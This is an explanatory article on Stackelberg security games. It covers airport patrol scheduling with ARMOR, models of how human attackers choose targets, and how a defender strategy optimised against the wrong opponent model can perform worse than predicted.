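# When a strategy is optimised against the wrong model of a human opponent

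## What does it mean to design a strategy against a model of the opponent?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. Security agencies use it to plan patrols, and the standard example is Los Angeles International Airport. The airport has eight terminals, and its police had too few dog teams to keep one in each at all times, the computer scientist Milind Tambe told Lo in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*.

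A fixed timetable is a poor answer to this shortage, because an attacker can watch the terminals for a while and then pick a place and an hour without dogs. So the police wanted to randomise the patrols. With three teams, the dogs might go to terminals 1, 3 and 6 one day and to 2, 4 and 6 on another. Crowded terminals should have a higher chance of a patrol than quiet ones, because an attack there would do more harm. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program Tambe's group built to work out these odds. The police began using it for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November.

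ARMOR needed two inputs that nobody could look up. One was the value of each possible outcome to each side. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that airport safety experts supplied these values in long consultations and ultimately tied them to the number of lives an attack might take. The other was a rule for how an attacker picks a target after watching the patrols. The designers assumed that each type of attacker picks whichever target is best for that type. If real attackers choose differently, the computed odds solve a different problem from the one the police have and may protect the airport less well than the designers calculated.

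### The security game

In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees the move and responds. A Stackelberg security game is the version with a defender who leads and an attacker who follows. There are $n$ targets. The defender has $r$ guards (or dog teams, or checkpoints), fewer than there are targets, and the attacker attacks one target. Four payoffs describe each target $t$:

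- $R_d(t)$, the defender's reward if the attack meets a guard
- $P_d(t)$, the defender's penalty if it doesn't
- $R_a(t)$, the attacker's reward if there is no guard
- $P_a(t)$, the attacker's penalty if there is one

A guard at the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so $R_d(t) > P_d(t)$ and $R_a(t) > P_a(t)$. Guards at other targets don't affect either side's payoff.

One player's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the game is not necessarily zero-sum. Pita and colleagues point out that an attacker may gain from the publicity even if the police catch him. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that both sides can be better off when an attacker switches from a sensitive, heavily guarded target to an open one that the defender cares little about. This matters because several of the ideas below become equivalent in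 a zero-sum game.

A pure strategy for the defender is one placement of the guards, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over placements. There can be a great many placements (the largest dog-patrol game that Pita and colleagues built had 784), but the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has a guard. A mixed strategy can therefore be described much more briefly by its coverage $x_t$, the probability that target $t$ has a guard. If a defender guards targets 1 and 2 half the time, and targets 2 and 3 the other half, the coverage is ½, 1 and ½. If any guard can stand at any target, the defender can choose any coverage values between 0 and 1 that add up to at most $r$, the number of guards.

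Each side's expected value from an attack on $t$ is a weighted average of two payoffs:

$$U_d(t) = x_t R_d(t) + (1 - x_t) P_d(t)$$

$$U_a(t) = x_t P_a(t) + (1 - x_t) R_a(t)$$

More coverage at a target raises the first and lowers the second. Because there are only $r$ guards, raising coverage at one target usually means lowering it at another.

### Commitment and best response

A defender who commits to a mixed strategy fixes the odds of each guard placement and sticks to them, so the attacker knows the odds but not where the guards are today. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) distinguishes this from drawing a placement at random and then committing to the result, since an attacker who sees the result knows exactly where to go. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) sets out the usual argument that attackers believe the odds because of the defender's reputation.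 The defender plays day after day in view of potential attackers, who come to know the frequencies.

A best response is an action that gives the follower the highest expected value against the leader's strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues use a small game, not itself about guards, to show what the leader can gain by committing to a strategy. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
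|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives the leader a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. If the follower then chooses d, the leader averages 2.5.

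That "if" matters because the follower is exactly indifferent, and choosing c would leave the leader with 0.5. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the solution that security planners have mostly used, the leader picks the best commitment on the assumption that the follower best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a security game, the defender finds the targets with the highest $U_a(t)$ under each possible coverage, takes the best $U_d(t)$ among them as the value of that coverage, and chooses the coverage with the highest value.

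The tie-breaking rule is partly a technical convenience. If the leader plays b with probability 0.51, d is strictly better for the follower and the leader averages 2.49. With probability 0.501, the leader averages 2.499. The leader can get as close to 2.5 as they like, but without the rule no commitment reaches it, so there would be no best strategy.

Still, the rule hides how fragile the leader's optimal commitment can be. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) studied games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They proved that, with probability one, whenever the optimal commitment requires randomising, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. The leader can move slightly away from the tie, as above, but a slightly careless follower may still choose the harmful option. The theorem doesn't apply directly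 to security games, because they have repeated payoffs that a random draw would almost never produce. The same concern applies, though, because an optimal coverage often leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

### The maximin strategy

A defender who distrusts every assumption about the attacker can plan for the worst case. The maximin strategy is the coverage that maximises the lowest $U_d(t)$. It requires neither a response rule nor the attacker's payoffs.

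Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker values all three targets equally, while the defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack on the first, second or third, and 0 for failing to stop one. To minimise the attacker's payoff, the defender should cover each target a third of the time. To maximise its own worst-case payoff (the maximin strategy), the defender should instead cover them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives it an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target is attacked. In a zero-sum game, both strategies and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) would give the defender the same expected payoff.

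This caution can mean forgoing a large gain. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) describes a game with one guard in which maximin keeps the guard at target 1 permanently. The guard's presence there improves the defender's payoff only from −7 to −6, while at target 2 it would improve the payoff from −6 to 5. Maximin still keeps the guard at target 1 because it maximises only the worst-case payoff, which would fall below −6 if the guard spent any time elsewhere.

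### Predicted value, realised value and regret

The attacker's side of all this fits into one object. A response model $q$ gives, for each coverage $x$, the probability $q_t(x)$ that the attacker chooses target $t$. These probabilities add up to 1. The SSE puts all the probability on the attacker's best target, with ties going the defender's way, while maximin in effect puts it all on the target that is worst for the defender. Models of human choice usually spread it out. Given a response model, the defender's value is

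$$V(x; q) = \sum_t q_t(x)\, U_d(t).$$

The designer picks an assumed model, $\hat{q}$, and chooses the coverage $\hat{x}$ that maximises $V(x; \hat{q})$. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) writes the defender's problem in this form for one family of human-choice models. Coverage changes both what an attack on each target is worth and where the attack is likely to go. The second effect comes entirely from the model, so a designer comparing two coverages has to trust $\hat{q}$'s predictions for both, even for coverages that no attacker has ever faced.

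Let $q^*$ be the true response, the way the opponent in fact chooses. Three quantities follow:

$$\text{predicted value} = V(\hat{x}; \hat{q})$$

$$\text{realised value} = V(\hat{x}; q^*)$$

$$\text{regret} = \max_x V(x; q^*) - V(\hat{x}; q^*)$$

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules for airport police dogs with an even random spread. For one Friday, ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37 with three teams, while the even spread scored −1.47 with six. Both scores are predictions that assume the attacker responds optimally. *AI for Social Impact* acknowledges that attacks are so rare that evaluating the system against real ones was hardly possible.

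Predicted and realised value use the same coverage, so every $U_d(t)$ is the same in both. Only the weights differ:

$$V(\hat{x}; \hat{q}) - V(\hat{x}; q^*) = \sum_t \left[\hat{q}_t(\hat{x}) - q^*_t(\hat{x})\right] U_d(t)$$

If real attackers choose targets where an attack would badly hurt the defender more often than expected, the difference is positive and the defender does worse than planned. It is negative, and the defender does better than planned, if they choose less important targets more often than expected.

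In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found that the same strategy can do better or worse than predicted, depending on how the attacker behaves. Their defender places decoys in a simulated computer network of 16 machines, and the SSE strategy has a predicted value of −77.55. Against an attacker who usually goes for the best target but sometimes picks a machine at random, its actual value was −71.31, because random picks often land on machines that matter less to the defender. Against an attacker who treats nearly equal targets as equal and chooses whichever of them is worst for the defender, it was −78.87.

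There is some reason to expect a strategy optimised against a model to do worse than predicted more often than better. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone ranks options by imperfect estimates and takes the top one, its true value tends to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because the top option is likely to be one that was overestimated. It is only a tendency, and an attacker's blunders can easily outweigh it.

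Regret can't be negative, because the maximum in its definition runs over every coverage available to the defender, including $\hat{x}$, so the best value against the true response is at least the value $\hat{x}$ earns. Where ties leave no exact maximum, the best value means the highest value the defender can approach. *Making the most of Our Regrets* (Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, 2015) works through a case with two targets in which the designer is unsure of the payoffs. The defender chose coverage of 0.35 and 0.65. Under one possible set of payoffs, that earned −0.14, while 0.48 and 0.52 would have earned 2.06. The regret is 2.20, although the two choices differ by only 13 percentage points of coverage on each target.

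A strategy can also have regret when its predicted value is exactly right. In the earlier example, the leader tosses a coin between a and b and predicts 2.5. Suppose the follower ignores payoffs and plays d out of habit. The leader still gets 2.5 on average, so nothing seems wrong. But always playing a would have earned 3 against this follower, so the regret is 0.5. The difference between predicted and realised value depends only on how the opponent responds to the strategy in use. Regret also depends on how the opponent would have responded to other strategies, so a leader who never tries them can't observe it directly.

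### A game with three targets and one guard

*Monotonic Maximin* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) gives a game small enough to check by hand. The defender has one guard, so the coverages add up to at most 1.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, target covered ($R_d$) | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Defender, target uncovered ($P_d$) | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Attacker, target uncovered ($R_a$) | 3 | 10 | 4 |
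| Attacker, target covered ($P_a$) | −10 | −4 | −10 |

Suppose the defender splits the guard's time evenly, so that each $x_t$ is 1/3. At target 1 the defender's expected value is (1/3)(7) + (2/3)(−10) = −4.33, and the attacker's is (1/3)(−10) + (2/3)(3) = −1.33. The same sums for the other two targets give:

| Coverage of 1/3 each | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's value $U_d(t)$ | −4.33 | −2.00 | −6.00 |
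| Attacker's value $U_a(t)$ | −1.33 | 5.33 | −0.67 |

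## Which models of human choice do designers assume?

With even coverage, target 2 is worth 5.33 to the attacker and the other two targets have negative value, so target 2 seems the obvious choice. Few games are this lopsided, and designers have made quite different assumptions about how people choose in the rest. Some assume that attackers find the best target or one nearly as good, while others assume that attackers misjudge the odds or make random errors.

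### Best response and near-best response

The strictest assumption, used in the SSE, is that the attacker always best-responds, so $q_t(x)$ is 1 for the best target and 0 for all others. This rule isn't based on any psychological theory. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015) consider it justified for terrorism, where an attacker has the time and motive to plan a single attack carefully, but weak for urban crime.

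A defender who expects this attacker guards each tempting target just enough to make it no better than the others, and leaves poor targets unguarded. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) computes such a coverage for a game with eight targets and three guards. It puts no guard on target 6, where an attacker stands to gain 1 or lose 10. The guards elsewhere bring all eight targets to a value of about 1 for the attacker, so the tie-breaking rule determines which target is attacked. The defender would get about 5.8 from an attack on target 2, but −6 from an attack on target 6.

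A milder assumption is that people get close to the best target but may not hit it, because they have limited time and ability to calculate. The attacker may then choose anything in the set

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{t : U_a(t) \ge \max_k U_a(k) - \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the designer sets. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, have the defender maximise the lowest $U_d(t)$ in this set. They don't suppose that the attacker wants to hurt the defender. They plan for the worst target in the set as a precaution, and they need no probabilities for the targets in it.

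The value the defender can guarantee this way never rises as the margin grows. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds twice the attacker's largest payoff, the set contains every target and the coverage becomes the maximin strategy. In a zero-sum game the margin makes no difference, because any target that is worse for the attacker is better for the defender.

The model's weakness is that it fully accounts for a target just inside the margin but ignores one just outside it. When Yang and colleagues had people play the attacker, 67% of choices missed the best-response target. With payoffs between −10 and 10, a margin of about 2.5 points still excluded 35% of choices.

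Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough, leads to the same set. In the decoy game of Rahman and colleagues, one satisficing attacker picks whichever of several nearly equal machines is worst for the defender. This is exactly the attacker that Pita and colleagues plan for. A second satisficer chooses uniformly at random from the set, so each target in it has probability $1/|B_\varepsilon|$.

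### Misjudged odds

An attacker may also calculate well from the wrong probabilities. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and that they move away from this starting point slowly as evidence comes in. Pita and colleagues turn this anchoring bias into a formula. If the defender uses placement $i$ with probability $x_i$, and there are $m$ possible placements, the attacker perceives

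$$x'_i = \alpha \frac{1}{m} + (1 - \alpha)\, x_i.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker believes the defender's actions are all equally likely, whatever the defender does, and at $\alpha = 0$ the attacker sees their true probabilities. The designer sets $\alpha$ low for an attacker who is likely to watch often and carefully. Pita and colleagues also considered Bayesian updating, but it would require the defender to know on which days the attacker was watching. They also judged the psychological evidence for anchoring to be stronger.

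With eight doors and three guards, each door has a guard in 3/8 of all placements, so perceived coverage moves towards 3/8. At $\alpha = 0.15$, a door with coverage of 0.64 looks like 0.60, and a door with no coverage looks like 0.06. A defender who relies on this bias guards the tempting doors somewhat more than she would against an attacker who best-responds, and the poor ones somewhat less. The program COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption) combines anchoring with the margin. The attacker uses the perceived probabilities to find the targets within $\varepsilon$ of the best, while the defender's payoff depends on the real probabilities.

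Level-1 reasoning comes from a theory in which people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player. In a security game, a level-1 attacker picks the target with the highest $U_a(t)$ against a defender who randomises evenly, which is the same as anchoring with $\alpha = 1$ and no margin. The real coverage does not affect the choice, so a defender who was sure of this model could place a guard on the predicted target. Yang and colleagues leave level-k models out because their attacker sees the defender's strategy and doesn't need to guess it. Rahman and colleagues include a level-1 attacker among several ways a defender's model might be wrong.

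Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes both the probabilities and the payoffs. A weighting function $\pi$ replaces each probability $p$, and a value function $v$ replaces each payoff $C$:

$$\pi(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma)^{1/\gamma}}$$

$$v(C) = C^{a} \text{ if } C \ge 0, \qquad v(C) = -\theta(-C)^{b} \text{ if } C < 0$$

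The attacker then picks the target with the highest prospect, $\pi(x_t)\,v(P_a(t)) + \pi(1-x_t)\,v(R_a(t))$. Yang and colleagues take $a = b = 0.88$, $\theta = 2.25$ and $\gamma = 0.64$ from the psychological literature. With these values, the attacker treats a 5% chance as 12% and a 95% chance as 82%, and values a gain of 10 at 7.6 and a loss of 10 at −17.1. Such attackers overreact to a small chance that a target is guarded, and they are drawn to targets with small penalties. Their choice is still completely predictable, because they all attack the target with the highest prospect.

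### Random errors

Quantal response drops that predictability. The attacker chooses better targets more often, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the logit form,

$$q_t(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_a(k)}}.$$

Quantal response came from research on how people choose among a fixed list of options, and the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought it into game theory in 1995. Its rationality parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 (random choice) to infinity (best response). The probability of an attack on target $j$ divided by that for target $k$ is $e^{\lambda(U_a(j) - U_a(k))}$, where $U_a$ is the attacker's expected payoff. At $\lambda = 0.76$, an advantage of one point makes a target 2.1 times as likely to be attacked. If a designer doubles every payoff, $\lambda$ has to halve for the predictions to stay the same, so a value estimated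 in one game has to be rescaled before it is used in a game with a different payoff scale.

The main consequence for the defender is that every target has some chance of being attacked. The model also needs no tie-breaking rule, because equally attractive targets get equal shares of the attacks.

Rahman and colleagues found that an attacker with a higher $\lambda$ is not always more dangerous. In a network of eight machines, the defender's best result was −47.34 against an attacker with $\lambda = 0.1$, −51.19 against one with $\lambda = 0.5$, and −48.94 against a perfect best-responder. The moderately confused attacker, with $\lambda = 0.5$, therefore did the most damage of the three.

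The logit formula is what one gets if the attacker adds a random error to each target's value and then picks the highest total, provided that the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Probit response uses normally distributed errors instead:

$$q_t(x) = \Pr\left[U_a(t) + \eta_t \ge U_a(k) + \eta_k \text{ for all } k\right], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, s^2)$$

Rahman and colleagues set $s = \pi/(\lambda\sqrt{6})$, where $\pi$ is the ordinary constant, so that the logit and probit errors have the same spread. The two models then differ mainly in how often they predict bad blunders. With $\lambda = 0.76$ and two targets six points apart, logit predicts that 1.0% of attacks hit the worse one, and probit predicts 0.6%. Under the cruder $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, the attacker best-responds with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise picks any of the $n$ targets with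 equal probability, so a disastrous blunder is as likely as a trivial one.

Other designers keep the random errors but change what they assume the attacker maximises. Yang and colleagues suspected that people are drawn to the least guarded target simply because it is the least guarded, so they multiplied that target's weight in the logit formula by $e^{\lambda_s}$. They fitted $\lambda_s$ at 0.77, which more than doubles the weight.

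Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further and dropped expected value. In their subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker adds up the numbers on the screen, each with its own weight:

$$\hat{U}_a(t) = w_1 x_t + w_2 R_a(t) + w_3 P_a(t), \qquad q_t(x) = \frac{e^{\hat{U}_a(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\hat{U}_a(k)}}$$

Adding a probability to a payoff makes no sense as a calculation of expected value. The model's designers defend this by arguing that people may use simple rules of thumb, and that simple weighted sums have predicted well in other fields. The published weights are −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty.

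With these weights, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points cuts its odds of attack, relative to any other target, by 63%, whatever the attacker's reward and penalty there. Under logit response with $\lambda = 0.76$, the same increase cuts the odds by 65% if the reward and penalty are 14 points apart, but by only 26% if they are 4 points apart. The two models therefore give different estimates of how much a guard deters attacks on low-stakes targets.

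The eight-target game shows how far the assumptions pull the guards around. Target 2 tempts the attacker, with a reward of 8 and a penalty of −1, and an unguarded attack there costs the defender only 2. Target 6 has little to offer the attacker, but an unguarded attack there costs the defender 6. Yang and colleagues list these coverages:

| Assumed attacker | Coverage of target 2 | Coverage of target 6 |
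|---|---|---|
| Perfect best response | 0.78 | 0 |
| COBRA | 0.53 | 0 |
| Prospect theory, standard numbers | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Logit, λ = 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Logit with extra pull of the least guarded target | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Maximin (no model) | 0.18 | 0.45 |

### Fitting the parameters

Most of these models have numbers in them that somebody has to estimate from choices people have made. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that gives the observed choices the highest probability. If $N_t$ of $N$ people chose target $t$, the logarithm of that probability under logit response is

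$$\log L(\lambda) = \lambda \sum_t N_t U_a(t) - N \log \sum_t e^{\lambda U_a(t)}.$$

The log-likelihood is concave in $\lambda$, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and a computer can find it from any starting point. At the maximum, the average $U_a$ that the model predicts equals the average $U_a$ of the targets that people chose. With several games, one adds up their log-likelihoods.

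Yang and colleagues estimated $\lambda = 0.76$ from data that Pita and colleagues had collected. They then recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play 35 games each, and the same method gave 0.55. The difference matters less for the overall pattern of guards than it may seem, but it illustrates that $\lambda$ describes a group of people in a set of games and isn't a constant of human nature.

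The SUQR weights are also fitted by maximum likelihood, and the likelihood again has a single peak. Nguyen and colleagues fitted them to the choices of 33 people in 10 games. Prospect theory predicts one target with certainty, so a single person who chose differently would make the likelihood zero. Yang and colleagues therefore tried 320,000 combinations of its four parameters and kept the one that predicted the most choices correctly.

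### Three models at even coverage

In the three-target game with coverage of 1/3 each, the attacker's values are −1.33, 5.33 and −0.67. Logit response with $\lambda = 0.76$ gives the targets weights of $e^{-1.01} = 0.36$, $e^{4.05} = 57.6$ and $e^{-0.51} = 0.60$. For SUQR, coverage is the same everywhere and cancels out, which leaves $0.37 R_a(t) + 0.15 P_a(t)$, or −0.39, 3.10 and −0.02. Dividing each weight by the total gives the predictions:

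| Share of attacks | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Defender's predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.00 |
| Logit, λ = 0.76 | 1% | 98% | 1% | −2.06 |
| SUQR, published weights | 3% | 93% | 4% | −2.23 |

Anchoring, level-1 reasoning and prospect theory with its standard parameter values also predict that every attack will be on target 2, as does near-best response with any margin below 6. Attack data collected under this coverage would therefore hardly help to distinguish the models.

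The small gap between logit and SUQR would do little to help a designer tell them apart either. If people follow SUQR and a designer fits logit response to their choices, the fitted $\lambda$ would be about 0.52, and the two models would agree on every target to within a tenth of a percentage point. The data would look like excellent support for logit response, but they would contain no information about $w_1$, the weight on coverage, and coverage is the only thing the defender can change.

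If the defender now changes coverage to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, logit with $\lambda = 0.52$ predicts that 21% of attacks go to target 2, while SUQR predicts 5%. To tell the models apart, a designer needs data on attackers' choices when coverage differs a lot between targets, preferably under several such coverages.

### Computing a strategy against quantal response

With a fitted model in hand, the defender has to find the coverage with the highest predicted value. For logit response that value is a fraction:

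$$V(x; q) = \frac{\sum_t e^{\lambda U_a(t)}\, U_d(t)}{\sum_t e^{\lambda U_a(t)}}$$

Coverage appears in the exponents and also in $U_d(t)$, and the result is not concave. On a concave function, the value halfway between two points is never below the average of their values, and a search that keeps going uphill always ends at the top. The three-target game breaks this rule. With $\lambda = 0.76$:

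| Coverage | Share of attacks on target 2 | Defender's predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 47% | −2.55 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 4% | −8.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | under 1% | −9.97 |

The average of the top and bottom rows is −6.26, well above the −8.10 in the row halfway between them. As the guard spends more time at target 2, attacks shift quickly from it to the two thinly guarded targets. After that, further coverage deters few additional attacks. With many targets, several such shifts can produce several peaks, and an uphill search may stop on a low one.

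BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), the method of Yang and colleagues, starts from a random coverage and climbs to the nearest peak. It repeats this 300 times and keeps the highest peak it finds, which may not be the highest overall. In small problems this may not matter. Rahman and colleagues used 50 random starts on networks of up to 16 machines, and the best values from repeated runs agreed to within 0.01. SUQR leads to a problem of the same form, and Nguyen and colleagues solve it in the same way.

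For larger problems, Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, search for the best value instead of the best coverage. They write the fraction as $N(x)/D(x)$ and guess a value $r$. Since $D(x)$ is always positive, a coverage $x$ earns at least $r$ exactly when $rD(x) - N(x)$ is zero or less. If such a coverage exists, the true maximum is at least $r$ and the next guess is higher. Otherwise, the next guess is lower. In the three-target game, the search could start between −2.06, which the defender earns by spreading coverage evenly, and 10, the defender's largest reward, and each guess would halve that interval.

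Each check is still a hard problem, and they give two ways to do it. GOSAQ replaces each $x_t$ with a new variable, $y_t = e^{-\lambda(R_a(t) - P_a(t))x_t}$, which turns the check into a convex problem, where any local optimum is also global. GOSAQ can then get as close to the true optimum as the user likes. That guarantee fails when there are limits on how guards can be assigned. An air marshal, for example, can't land in one city and take the next flight from another.

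PASAQ handles such constraints by replacing each curve in the problem with $K$ short straight lines. The check becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem type with good software. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and the other depends on where the search stops. In simulations, PASAQ with more than about ten lines per curve did almost as well as GOSAQ, while BRQR fell behind as the number of targets grew. The US Coast Guard used PASAQ in a system called PROTECT to plan patrols in the port of Boston.

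### Which model fits people best?

The evidence favours models with random errors over models that predict a single target. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of choices in 70 games. It was 0.76 for best response, at least 0.81 for prospect theory, and between 0.21 and 0.23 for the three quantal response models. The comparison gives quantal response some advantage, since any model that puts 100% on one target will score badly when people choose different targets. But people did choose different targets, and a defender needs to predict how often they will choose each one.

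Among the models with random errors, SUQR has done better than plain logit. Nguyen and colleagues compared predicted and observed choices in 100 new sets of payoffs, using a chi-squared test to check whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Logit with $\lambda = 0.76$ passed in 8% of the games and SUQR in 51%. The comparison favoured SUQR, because its weights came from the same collection of games as the test, while logit's 0.76 came from an older experiment.

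A larger study compared nine models, for the group as a whole and person by person, using three experiments in which more than 1,000 people played over 25,000 security games. Choices were broadly consistent with maximising utility, but people avoided heavily guarded targets even when the reward or expected value there was high. Unlike plain logit, SUQR can represent this caution because it gives coverage a large separate weight.

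In two of the three experiments, choices also depended on the *defender's* payoffs, even after the researchers had allowed for the attacker's own. None of the formulas above includes this influence, except where an attacker is assumed to break ties or choose within a margin based on the defender's payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues had tried a version of SUQR with two extra weights for the defender's reward and penalty. Both weights were small and positive (0.07 and 0.09), and the longer formula passed the test in 44% of games, slightly fewer than the short one. The influence seems real, but adding it to the formula may not improve the predictions.

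Abbasi and colleagues studied a different kind of crime, using a game in which 167 players moved around a metro map with six stations, collecting stars and trying to avoid two patrolling officers. A player who met an officer forfeited only the stars at that station, and players could change their plans as they went. They compared nine models, after dropping a tenth that turned out to be identical to another once fitted. On data held back from the fitting, the typical error in predicted shares was 0.196 for perfect rationality, 0.187 for logit response, 0.175 for the simplest SUQR model and 0.164 for the best combination of SUQR with prospect theory. The ranking agrees with the earlier work, although the difference between the last two models was not statistically significant.

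More surprisingly, players in the two best-fitting models weighed probabilities in the opposite way to prospect theory, in which people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. They treated coverage below about 13% as lower than it was and higher coverage as higher. With the fitted values of one of these models, 5% coverage counts as 3% and 50% counts as 77%. A defender who used the weighting function from psychology textbooks would expect a token patrol to deter people, but these players more or less ignored it.

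Even this reversal depends on the model in which the weighting function is fitted. Abbasi and colleagues also fitted one inside a model based on expected reward, using the same players and games, and got the shape that prospect theory predicts, in which people treat a 5% chance as if it were 24%. That model used a different estimate of where the officers were and fitted the data less well, so the reversed shape has better support.

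## Why can the best strategy against one opponent be a bad one against another?

With the guard's time split evenly, the defender in the three-target game loses about 2 points. A defender who expects a perfect best response can do much better on paper, by making all three targets equally attractive. The attacker's value for target 1 starts at 3 and falls by 13 points as coverage goes from 0 to 1. For target 2 it starts at 10 and falls by 14, and for target 3 it starts at 4 and falls by 14. If all three end up at the same value $u$ and the coverages add up to one guard, then

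$$\frac{3-u}{13} + \frac{10-u}{14} + \frac{4-u}{14} = 1,$$

which gives $u = 1.05$ and the SSE coverage that Jiang and colleagues list for this game:

| SSE coverage | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.15 | 0.6393 | 0.2107 |
| Attacker's value $U_a(t)$ | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Defender's value $U_d(t)$ | −7.45 | 3.51 | −7.47 |

All three targets are best responses for the attacker, who picks target 2 under the tie-breaking rule. The defender's predicted value is therefore 0.6393(10) + 0.3607(−8) = 3.51.

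Suppose that attackers follow logit response. They choose targets of equal value with equal probability whatever $\lambda$ is, so a third of the attacks go to each target. The defender earns (−7.45 + 3.51 − 7.47)/3 = −3.80, more than 7 points below the prediction.

The defender does even worse against SUQR attackers, earning −6.05. Reward and penalty alone give target 2 a score of 3.10, compared with −0.39 for target 1 and −0.02 for target 3, but its 64% coverage subtracts 6.30. With coverage included for all three targets, the scores are −1.87, −3.20 and −2.10, so about 49% of attacks go to target 1, 13% to target 2 and 39% to target 3. This is only an illustration, because Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights in games with eight targets and three guards. But it makes sense that the defender does worse, because the strategy relies on attackers choosing the target that is usually guarded,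 and these attackers tend to avoid guards.

An attacker who breaks ties against the defender picks target 3, for −7.47.

The maximin strategy equalises the defender's own values instead of the attacker's, so the defender does equally well whichever target the attacker chooses. If each target is worth $v$ to the defender, the coverages are $(v+10)/17$, $(v+8)/18$ and $(v+10)/12$. They add up to 1 when $v = -4.38$, which gives coverages of 0.3306, 0.2011 and 0.4683.

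A third strategy is useful for comparison. The best coverage against logit attackers with $\lambda = 0.76$ is about 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29.

| True response | SSE coverage | Coverage for logit, λ = 0.76 | Maximin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, ties in the defender's favour | 3.51 | 0.64 | −4.38 |
| Logit, λ = 0.76 | −3.80 | −0.33 | −4.38 |
| SUQR, published weights | −6.05 | −2.07 | −4.38 |
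| Best response, ties against the defender | −7.47 | 0.64 | −4.38 |

Against a perfect best-responder, the SSE coverage beats maximin by 7.89 points. Its advantage shrinks to 0.58 against logit attackers, and against SUQR attackers it does worse than maximin, which assumes nothing about the attacker. The coverage optimised for logit attackers earns 0.64 against a perfect best-responder, where 3.51 was available, but it never scores below maximin against any attacker in the table.

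### How optimisation leads to ties

The optimisation made all three targets exactly equal in value to the attacker. At even coverage, target 2 is worth 5.33 to the attacker and the others are worth less than zero. Moving guard time to target 2 makes the expected attack less harmful as long as the attacker still prefers that target, so the defender keeps moving it until the attacker is about to switch. If the defender takes one more percentage point of coverage from the other two targets, a best-responding attacker switches to target 3 and the defender's value drops by 11 points.

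*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) describes ties as a recurring feature of security games, because coverage that makes a target clearly worse than the attacker's other options is wasted. A best-responding attacker would have stayed away from that target with less coverage. An efficient allocation removes the excess coverage, which also removes the margin for error.

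Bulinski and colleagues use simple geometry to prove a general version of the guard argument. For any one reply by the follower, the leader's mixed strategies to which it is a best response form a region with flat sides and corners. The follower's payoffs alone determine the region's shape. Within the region the follower's reply stays the same, so the leader's payoff is linear and reaches its maximum at a corner. If the leader has a single optimal commitment and it involves randomising, that corner must also belong to a neighbouring region, where a different reply is best. The follower is therefore indifferent between at least two replies at the optimum.

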